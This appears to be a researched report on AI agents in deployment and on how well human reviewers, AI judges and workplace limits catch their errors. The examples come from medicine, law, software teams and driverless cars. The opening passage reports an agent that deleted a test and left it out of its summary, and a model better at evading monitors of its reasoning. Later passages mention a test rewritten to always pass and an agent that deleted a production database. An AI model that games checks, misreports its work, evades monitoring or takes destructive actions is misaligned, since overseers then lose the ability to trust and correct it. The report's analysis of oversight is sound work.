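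Reading an agent's reasoning as well as its summary would have exposed the deleted test. But this safeguard may be weakening. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. He accepts that monitors with access to both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage, but he expects them to lose most of their value where it matters. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so its reports in tests may be more candid than its reports in deployment.

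A user can check the result directly instead of relying on the agent's report. A program that counted the tests before and after the agent's work would have detected the missing test. It would not have detected a test that the agent had kept but rewritten to always pass.

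## Do human reviewers and automated checkers catch the remaining errors?

If an agent's own report can't be trusted, a person or another system has to find its errors. Most firms use a person, and some add a second AI model. Much of the best evidence on how well either finds errors comes from medicine, where researchers can often establish the right answer.

### Doctors who saw right and wrong advice

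To measure how often reviewers catch AI errors, researchers need to know when the advice was wrong and what the reviewer would have decided without it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw the answers and cited sources from an AI system called CORA. The physicians judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own answers. CORA searched guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and used Llama-4 Scout, an open model from 2025.

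With CORA's help, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. They were less successful as reviewers of CORA. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions, so its answers alone would have been more accurate than the physicians' final ones.

| | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong | Total |
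|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| CORA wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

The physicians avoided 31 of CORA's 92 errors, or about a third. In all 31 cases, they had chosen the right answer before they saw CORA's. When a physician's first answer and CORA's answer were both wrong, the physician never went on to find the right one.

The 67 cases in the top row are the cost of the review. In most of them, the physician kept a wrong answer after seeing the right one. If an AI system is wrong on a share e of cases, and a reviewer catches a share c of its errors but spoils a share s of its right answers, review raises accuracy only if

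e × c > (1 − e) × s

Here the left side is 4.2% of decisions and the right side is 9.1%. If the AI were wrong only 1% of the time and the catch rate stayed the same, a reviewer who changed more than about one right answer in 300 to a wrong one would lower accuracy. Reviewers in ordinary work may make this mistake less often than these physicians did, because they usually start from the AI's draft rather than an answer of their own. A needless correction may also do less harm than the error it was meant to prevent.

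Citations made the physicians more willing to change their minds, whether or not CORA was right. Physicians who started with a wrong answer adopted CORA's correct answer 77% of the time if they thought at least one source supported it, and 34% of the time otherwise. Physicians who started with the right answer resisted CORA's wrong answer in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support it, but in only 8 of 23 cases when at least one seemed to.

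These last groups are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so wrong answers with a convincing source may simply have been harder to recognise. The physicians also had a good reason to trust citations, since CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters saw a supporting source and on 66% of the others. Citations were useful on average but misled the physicians in many of the cases where CORA was wrong.

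Explanations don't reliably help reviewers catch an AI's errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also describes two randomised trials, one of them from 2026, in which doctors working with an AI model did better than doctors using conventional resources but no better than the model alone.

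Over-reliance does little damage when the AI is rarely wrong. In a randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists read cases with and without AI, and the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. In 12 observations, or one for every ten wrong predictions, the pathologists' loss of accuracy met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. The pathologists didn't necessarily catch the other errors, because they may have been wrong in some of those cases without AI too.

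### Endoscopists who worked with AI and then without it

Bainbridge warned that people who supervise a machine lose the skills they need to correct it. This can be tested in colonoscopy, where doctors can use software that marks suspected growths on the screen and then work with it switched off. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

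The share of these colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The later patients were also slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. But the number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 before the software arrived to 1,382 afterwards. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. He also doubts that people with 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months.

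Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not change, though they were so rare that a modest fall could have gone undetected.

A newer trial in Norway found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

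| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases for either group. The margin of error for experienced doctors includes a modest loss but excludes one as large as the main Polish estimate. Neither study had a comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and the two used different software.

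Together, the studies cast doubt on a large loss of skill within months. They don't show what happens after years of use, or to people who never learn the job without AI. One early result on beginners is encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six endoscopists, found that those trained with AI did better on quality measures in later colonoscopies.

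A loss of unaided skill also matters less while the software is running. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without it. Patients would still depend on the doctors' own skills if the hospital lost its software for a day or the software didn't mark a growth.

### An AI checker in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses AI to check decisions that a clinician has already written down, whereas colonoscopy software prompts the doctor during the search. Penda's tool, AI Consult, reads the patient's record each time the clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis. It then shows a green tick for no concern, a yellow bell that the clinician may open, or a red alert that she must acknowledge before continuing, though she makes the final decision.

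Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied almost 40,000 visits in early 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. Independent physicians then rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had it. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model the tool used, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

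Most errors remained after the check. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. These rates are high partly because the raters counted omissions, such as not giving the patient advice, as errors.

The tool achieved much less in the first month, when treatment errors were 4.3% lower among clinicians who had it, a difference that could easily be chance. These clinicians left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same rate as in the other group, where the software recorded alerts but never displayed them.

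Penda staff watched clinicians at work and found that slow software was delivering alerts too late. They cut the average response time to under three seconds and adjusted the thresholds to reduce unnecessary alerts. They also coached clinicians and showed them how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits with unresolved alerts fell to about 20%. The study can't separate the effects of these changes, but Penda achieved the improvement without switching to a better model.

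The study also measures an AI checker's own errors, which is rare. The next table shows how often the independent physicians found a diagnostic error for each final colour the tool gave the diagnosis. The last column is a rough estimate because the number of visits of each colour has to be worked out from the published margins of error.

| Final verdict on diagnosis | Visits with a diagnostic error | Approximate share of all diagnostic errors |
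|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 16% |
| Yellow | 35% | 56% |
| Green | 21% | 28% |

By this measure, more than half of the red verdicts were false alarms, and about one green tick in five was wrong. A clinician who reconsidered only the diagnoses marked red would have missed most of the errors. If she also reconsidered those marked yellow, she would have had to review well over half of her diagnoses, usually without finding a mistake. For the choice of diagnostic tests, the error rate was about 30% for each colour, so the colours did not help to identify errors.

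The table somewhat understates the tool's performance, because clinicians had already fixed some of the errors it flagged. The physicians' ratings are also an imperfect standard, since two physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained a diagnostic error.

Fewer errors in the records did not produce a detectable improvement in patients' health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a randomised trial of the same tool at Penda with 9,691 patients and 103 clinicians. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others, with no significant difference after adjustment. Expert reviewers rated the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians with the tool more highly. Few patients in either group had a bad outcome, so the trial could have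 missed a small benefit. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

Clinicians in the trial also left much good advice unused. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered about 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinicians' response was unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Unlike the first study, the trial had no added incentives for clinicians to use the tool.

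Clinicians sometimes follow bad advice as well. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewed 1,469 records from 2024, when Penda used an earlier version of the tool. They found actively harmful advice in 115 records, and in 67 of these the advice appeared in the clinician's final notes, so clinicians kept out only 42% of it. In 118 other cases, clinicians fully removed a risk from their notes after using the tool. The early version thus removed more risks than it added, but not by a wide margin.

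Penda's own staff had earlier checked 100 outputs of that version and found none unsafe. If 7.8% of outputs were harmful, as the later review found, only about one in 3,000 random samples of that size would contain no harmful outputs. The two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards, which is a reason for firms to have outsiders audit their checkers.

### Invented citations in court

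In court filings, the reviewer is often a lawyer who signs the document. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI, usually a citation to a nonexistent case. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported a total of about 712 cases at the end of 2025. On 10 October 2026, the database listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill (2026).

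The number of cases has tripled in under ten months, but this doesn't show that lawyers or AI models have become less reliable. Nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI, or what share of the invented citations courts notice. Suppose people file 100,000 AI-assisted documents in one year, 1% contain an invented citation, and courts notice a tenth of those. The database gains 100 cases. The next year, people file 400,000, only 0.5% contain an invented citation, and courts, now more alert, notice a fifth of those. The database gains 400 cases even though the error rate has halved.

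Charlotin warns that the database doesn't cover the "necessarily wider" set of all fake citations. Many entries also involve people without a lawyer, so they aren't evidence about professional review. Occasionally the error comes from a source other than a chatbot. In one case, Bloomberg Law, an established research service, supplied a nonexistent citation, and the court declined to punish the lawyer who had relied on it.

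The cases that do involve lawyers show that a lawyer's signature on a filing doesn't guarantee that anyone checked it. American federal rules already make lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they sign. An invented case is among the easiest errors to catch, because anyone with a legal database can look it up, so lawyers who submitted one probably hadn't checked.

Lawyers who use specialised research software still need to check its output. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. It also mentions a new court rule that filings must include a statement verifying that the authorities cited exist and are cited accurately. The rule might prompt more lawyers to check, but some will probably sign the statement without doing so.

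A program can look up citations without the boredom that affects human reviewers. Charlotin has built a reference checker, PelAIkan, and describes a Kansas case in which the court had not established whether a brief contained invented material. By his account, the checker found at least two fabrications and several misrepresented sources. Finding a cited case in a database shows that it exists, but deciding whether it supports the lawyer's argument takes judgement.

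### AI models as judges

When no such lookup is possible, developers often ask a language model to judge the work, but these judges have several known biases. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) summarises studies in which models favoured longer answers, and in which reversing the order of two answers changed the verdict. An operator can partly guard against the order effect by asking twice, swapping the answers the second time, and sending the case to a person if the verdicts differ.

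Models can also be too strict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes "systematic overcorrection" by models judging whether code meets its requirements, meaning they tend to report faults in correct code. An agent that then tries to repair the code can introduce an error.

When a model judges its own answers alongside a rival's, its preference for its own work is hard to measure. If it scores its own answers at 8 out of 10 and the rival's at 6, it may be biased or its answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the judge's scores for its own answers with trusted ratings of the same answers. If the trusted rating is 7.5, the bias is half a point rather than the full two-point gap between the judge's scores.

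Models vary greatly in how much they favour their own answers. *UDA* (2025) compared models' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings. On one set of questions the bias ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models underrated their own answers. Hiding the models' names doesn't reliably reduce the bias. Larger models tended to favour their own answers even when the answers were anonymous, and did so less when they saw the names. Smaller models favoured their own answers more when they saw the names.

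In the Penda study, Korom and colleagues had two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, rate the same kinds of real patient records as the physicians. Each model agreed with the physicians about whether a patient's history contained an error slightly more often than two physicians agreed with each other. When experts disagree this much, an AI judge can be about as good as one more expert.

The tool's estimated reduction in treatment errors was 22% when GPT-4.1 rated the records, compared with 13% when physicians did. The models' ratings may have been more consistent, which would make a real effect easier to detect. They may also have been biased towards records that another OpenAI model had helped to shape. We can't tell from Korom and colleagues' results which explanation is right, so a firm that uses one company's models both to do the work and to grade it should have people grade a sample too.

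### When a second check adds protection

A second check is most useful when the checker has evidence that the first person or model lacked or didn't use, such as the text of a cited source or the purchase order behind an invoice. A checker that sees only an answer and the reasons given for it can judge whether they sound right, but will often pass a wrong answer that has a plausible source.

When there is no such evidence, it helps if the reviewer forms a view before seeing the AI's. The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues caught CORA's errors only when they had already reached the right answer themselves. Forming a view first takes about as long as doing the work without AI, so a firm can realistically do this only for a sample of cases or for those where an error would do great damage.

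An AI checker also needs some independence from the person it checks. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) warns that a model can repeat a clinician's suggested diagnosis as if it had reached the same conclusion independently, so the clinician doesn't get a real second opinion. AI Consult has a related problem because it reads only what the clinician has recorded. If she never asked about a symptom, the tool may flag the gap but can't supply the answer.

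A correct warning helps only if it arrives while there is still time to act on it. Penda first considered running its check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change, so it moved the check to when the clinician finished writing. A firm that reviews payments after sending them has the same problem, unless it can get the money back.

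Review doesn't make a decision more reliable when the reviewer has no independent evidence, too little time to form a view, or no practical way to stop the decision. Approval records look the same whether or not the review was effective, so a firm can't measure effectiveness by counting approvals. It can instead plant known errors in the work, such as refunds for the wrong amount, and count how many the reviewers catch before any money is paid out. It should also count how many correct refunds they change, since a reviewer who catches every planted error may still do more harm than good.

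## What happened when companies put AI agents and coding tools to work

Software companies record every change to their code and who reviewed it, so researchers can see what happens to code review when AI starts to write most of the code. Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues can inspect and comment on before somebody merges it into the shared code. If a merged change causes trouble, a developer can revert (undo) it.

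### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for the tools and set no limit on their use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

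The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The typical pull request had also grown from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers had not met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests.

AI may not have caused the whole increase, because developers chose when to start using it and how much. The main estimate in He et al. is that AI raised a developer's output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He et al. think these methods understate an effect that grows as people get used to the tools.

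The number of pull requests across the company rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The table scales the published shares to 100 pull requests in early 2025, so its figures are approximate.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
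| Automated AI review, with or without a person | 19 | 260 |

People commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, but human review grew much more slowly than the code did, and the number of changes that no person reviewed rose ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. The records don't show how carefully, if at all, reviewers read the changes they approved without comment.

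Changes that received review comments also took longer to merge. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of these changes took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merging. That threshold rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still about 73 in 2026. Delays across all changes fell again only because fewer changes received review comments. Late in the study, the company began letting software approve some changes automatically.

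The company's spending on Claude Code, its main tool, rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Spending per pull request rose more than tenfold, to about $19. The company's bill grew even though token prices fell, because its developers used the tools far more.

### Whether more defects got through

The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly. This suggests that weaker review did not let through a much larger share of bad changes. He and colleagues estimate that AI use raised the number of reverts per developer 1.4-fold and the number of all pull requests 1.8-fold, so the total number of failures of this kind still rose.

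The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. This means the share of unmerged pull requests rose from 9% to 15%. Because output had also doubled, the number of unmerged requests per developer rose from about two a month to almost seven. Some of the newest may still have been open when the data ended, but if developers abandoned most of them, a growing amount of AI's work was wasted before reaching a customer.

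Bug fixes also rose faster than new features, with fixes up 2.6-fold and features up 2.1-fold. This could mean that AI was creating more bugs or that developers had time to fix old ones. He and colleagues had no records of the bugs themselves, so they tested this indirectly. In the week after merging an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a fix in the same part of the company's code than after merging other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature there, so the extra fixes seem to reflect a busy period rather than repairs to the AI-written change.

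The results are good evidence against a sudden fall in quality. They are weaker evidence that undetected errors stayed level, since people revert a change only after noticing a fault and tracing it to that change. A rounding mistake that overcharges a few customers by a cent could go unnoticed for years. The company may also have used AI more for safer changes. Even if the fall in reverts per change is real, it could be because AI reviewers catch as much as people did, because the models write cleaner code, or because human review never caught many of the faults that lead to reverts.

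Studies cited by He and colleagues disagree about what happens to the code later. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) found that code written by agents churns more, meaning that developers later change or replace more of it. In a controlled experiment, developers found code written with AI no harder to maintain.

The company's experience may be unusual, because it was keen on AI and had many new projects. Output rose by 44% in code repositories started since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, where AI had left traces in 17% of pull requests by the end of the period. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of the requests without such traces, and the review rate was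 typically 8 percentage points lower for requests with them. Weighting by contributor removed the gap, which suggests a few very prolific people accounted for it. Among "fleet operators", who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

Automated review also creates some checking work. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers reported checking whether AI-generated comments on pull requests were valid. Interviews for the same study suggest that teams turned to AI review because they already had too many pull requests.

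He and colleagues' study covers the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which many developers regarded as large advances, but it cannot show how much the better models contributed. When the researchers looked for a jump in output after each release, they found one just as large after a fictitious release in August 2025, a month with no new model. Use of the tools was rising so steeply that output would have appeared to jump after any date in the period.

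### From code written to software released

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) asked in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* how much of the extra code turns into finished software. They combined public records from GitHub, where developers store and share code, with Microsoft's data on who used AI tools, covering more than 100,000 developers. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week a year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI today probably use it privately.

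The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that carry out an assigned task alone.

| Measure of activity | Level after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

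Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. If the two inputs have equal weight, which is a simplification, a stage produces

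Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is what arrives from the previous stage, H is human effort, and both are 1 before AI. (The exponent −3 is 1 − 1/0.25.) If X doubles and H stays the same, Y rises by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise Y by only 26%. If each reviewer could also do twice as much, Y would double. On this model, a system that only writes code better soon stops adding much, while one whose code needs less review, or that can take over the later stages, could add a great deal.

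The number of releases is an imperfect measure of finished software, because a team that publishes a new version every month makes 12 releases a year however much work it puts into each one. The 30% therefore probably understates the increase. For this reason, Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps in four large marketplaces. The number had risen since mid-2025 in most of them, but in none had total use of new apps in their first three months risen. A larger share of the apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have had time to discover them, and the data don't show which.

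Work can pile up at a later stage even if it contains no errors, so a bottleneck doesn't show that errors have moved there. The company that He and colleagues studied had a bottleneck in commented review and eased it by moving much of the checking to software, which may or may not have moved errors too. Demirer and colleagues' results are consistent with a bottleneck but don't establish that errors moved, because ratings and downloads were their only evidence on quality. Their data also leave out most software that companies write for business customers or for themselves.

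### Outages at Amazon

Outages are obvious failures, but it is often hard to agree on what part AI played in them. Amazon's retail website had several serious outages in one week of March 2026. One lasted six hours and blocked checkout and account access for millions of customers, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times obtained internal documents and reported that a briefing linked a "trend of incidents" to "Gen-AI assisted changes". By this account, junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change.

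Amazon denies introducing a new approval rule, and says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that AI wrote none of the code responsible, Fortune (2026) reports. In the one case it acknowledges, an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". The Financial Times saw two versions of the document for the meeting about the outages, and only the earlier one mentioned AI.

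Outsiders can't tell which account is closer to the truth, but in Amazon's version the failure passed through several layers of the system. The agent based its advice on an outdated page, and the engineer acted on that advice. A better model might have warned him that the page was old, but it could not have supplied the right procedure if nobody had written it down. A reviewer who examined only AI-written code would have missed the problem.

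Neither account gives the number of AI-assisted changes that caused no trouble, so the outages don't show that such changes are riskier than others. If engineers use AI for 80% of their changes, about 80% of the outages caused by changes will involve AI even if AI adds no risk.

If Amazon did introduce the rule, it moved work to senior engineers, whose time is scarce. Suppose 50 junior engineers each make 20 AI-assisted changes a week and a proper review takes 15 minutes. The reviews would take 250 hours a week, the full-time work of more than six senior engineers. If the company could spare only two, they would have about five minutes for each review.

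In April 2026 a coding agent deleted a start-up's production database and its backups within nine seconds, too quickly for any reviewer to step in. Mills (2026), in *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias*, attributes the deletion to a credential error and an access token that nobody had checked, in a process that required no human approval. Help Net Security's *AI compliance issues hit 2 in 5 large companies* (2026) also reports the incident. Narrower permissions would have made the agent's mistake harmless, and a company can restrict what an agent can delete without waiting for a better model.

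### How companies limit their agents

Many companies already restrict their agents in this way. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that had agents in use and surveyed 306 people who build them (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025). Their main results come from the 86 respondents whose systems were in production or on trial with real users, though not all answered every question.

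Reliability was the developers' biggest difficulty, and they dealt with it mainly by limiting the agent rather than improving the model. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. In 74%, developers relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. About half the agents served the company's own employees, and interviewed teams said they started there because mistakes did less harm and colleagues could monitor the agent. Even agents for outside customers usually assisted an expert, who checked the output before anyone used it.

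A limit of ten steps between human checks stops small errors from building up. The earlier agent, which gets 99% of its steps right, completes 37% of its 100-step tasks. If a person checks its work after every ten steps and repairs nine out of ten faulty stretches, each stretch ends correctly 99% of the time, and the whole task about 91% of the time. The model is unchanged, so the improvement comes from the person's ten checks and disappears if she starts approving the work without reading it.

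This kind of relocation can still be worthwhile. Interviewed teams reported that agents that took minutes to do a task were about ten times faster than people doing it by hand. Of the survey respondents who had compared their agent with other software or with human workers, 83% preferred the agent. These respondents and teams built the agents they were judging, but they had reasons to care about the result, and most had chosen a use in which checking an answer takes much less time than producing it.

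New models did not always help these teams. Developers had adjusted their instructions, tests and surrounding software to one model's behavior, and these could stop working with a newer model. One team kept old models running alongside new ones for this reason. About three-quarters of the teams also had no formal benchmark for their own work. They relied on experts' opinions or on A/B tests, which give different versions to different users, so they could easily miss a rare failure introduced by an upgrade.

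The sample over-represents the researchers' professional contacts and people who attend events about agents, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. It also leaves out projects that companies cancelled because the agent was too unreliable, so the typical attempt to deploy an agent probably went worse than these did. Pan and colleagues present their percentages as evidence of how developers work, not as fixed estimates for all companies.

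The results are also more than a year old. The best models in use at the time included Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, and leading models can now finish tasks several times longer. Some teams have probably relaxed their limits. But full deployment was still uncommon in August 2026, when 13% of business leaders surveyed for BSI, the British standards body, said their company had agents in full operation.

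### What surveys of AI failures count

The same survey found that three-quarters of the companies had experienced an AI failure in the past year, and 92% of those had experienced more than one, according to Mynavi News' *BSI、日本企業の74%が過去1年にAIの不具合を経験したとする調査レポートを公開* (2026). Figures from other recent surveys range from 31% to 80%. One survey was done for IBM (Market Business News' *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*), one for the software company Dataiku (TechRadar's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue*), and one by Sapio Research (Help Net Security's report).

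| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSI | 1,287 business leaders in nine countries | Any failure, including a hallucination or an agent that did not work as intended | 75% |
| IBM | 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees | An AI-related incident that reached the board or senior leaders | 80% |
| Sapio Research | 1,000 senior leaders at large companies | An AI-related compliance or governance issue | 40% |
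| Dataiku | 685 chief information officers in eight countries | An agent that broke a policy and affected the business or a customer | 31% |

Much of the spread must come from differences in what the surveys asked and who answered. BSI's definition is so broad that it is surprising a quarter of companies reported no failure, since anyone who uses a chatbot regularly for a year is likely to see a hallucination. IBM's definition sounds narrower, but its figure was higher, perhaps because it surveyed only large organisations, which use more AI and have more that can go wrong.

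None of these percentages is a failure rate. If a company runs n tasks a year and each has an independent chance f of failing, its chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If companies each run 10,000 tasks and one task in about 7,200 fails, about 75% of them will have at least one failure. At 100,000 tasks each, one failure in about 72,000 produces the same share. As companies use AI more, the share with at least one failure will therefore approach 100% even if the systems become much more reliable.

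Reporting bias distorts the figures in both directions. Companies can report only the failures they notice, and only 47% of those in BSI's survey had a process for managing AI incidents. A year earlier, IT Brief UK reported that 32% had a process for recording AI errors, although the two questions may not be equivalent. Suppose two companies each have 100 failures a year. One follows up every complaint and finds 60, while the other hears about two. Both would answer yes to a survey question about whether they had any failures, but in a count of incidents the careful company would look 30 times worse. If the careless company started keeping better records, its count would rise even if its AI stayed the same.

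The sponsors' interests may push the figures up. BSI published the first standard for managing AI and certifies companies that meet it, IBM sells AI and consulting, and Dataiku sells software for building and managing AI systems. Sponsors with something to sell have little reason to define failure narrowly, though this doesn't make their results false. People who have had trouble with AI may also be more willing to answer questions about it.

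Among companies in BSI's survey that had failures, 44% mentioned wasted working time, 30% a security breach, 28% an effect on safety and 27% a financial loss. Wasted time was the most common answer, which fits the view that many model errors create extra work for staff, though the survey did not measure how much. BSI also published an estimate that agent failures put up to 3.6% of annual revenue at risk, compared with 2.5% for hallucinations and 0.1% for customer-service chatbots. These figures are upper limits from an economic model, not recorded losses.

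Surveys provide even weaker evidence about causes. Leaders in the Sapio survey said process problems contributed to 84% of their incidents. For example, an approval step designed for human staff may come too late once an agent does the work, or one department may pass a job to another without a record of what the agent has already done. The 84% figure is weaker evidence for relocation than it looks, because most failures have several causes. If an agent misreads an order and nobody checks it, a leader could truthfully blame the process and an engineer could truthfully blame the model. Employees in the same survey also described redoing work by hand when they couldn't tell how the AI had reached its answer, and no count of incidents would include that effort.

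Public databases also miss incidents that nobody makes public. The AI Incident Database gained 179 entries between August and October 2026, and the largest group concerned agents that acted on outside systems without permission, according to Mills. A deleted database or a break-in makes the news, but a refund for the wrong amount rarely does. To find out how its own agents usually fail, a company would have to check a random sample of finished jobs, including ones that nobody complained about.

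## What driverless cars show

Driverless cars have a public failure record, which office agents lack. American operators must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and police records show how often people crash in the same cities. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has the longest record. It opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and had more than 4,000 vehicles in 15 cities by September 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. The cars drive only in places and conditions the company has chosen.

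### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance. The counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published crash reductions. The intervals are approximate and account only for chance variation in Waymo's crashes, not for errors in the human benchmark.

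| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Waymo's researchers build the benchmark from police-reported crashes and estimates of how far people drive in the same counties. They leave out freeways and give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, since busy districts have more crashes. They also raise the number of human injury crashes, because a federal study estimated that 32% go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The methods are described in peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's own researchers, including one by Kusano and colleagues that covers 56.7 million miles.

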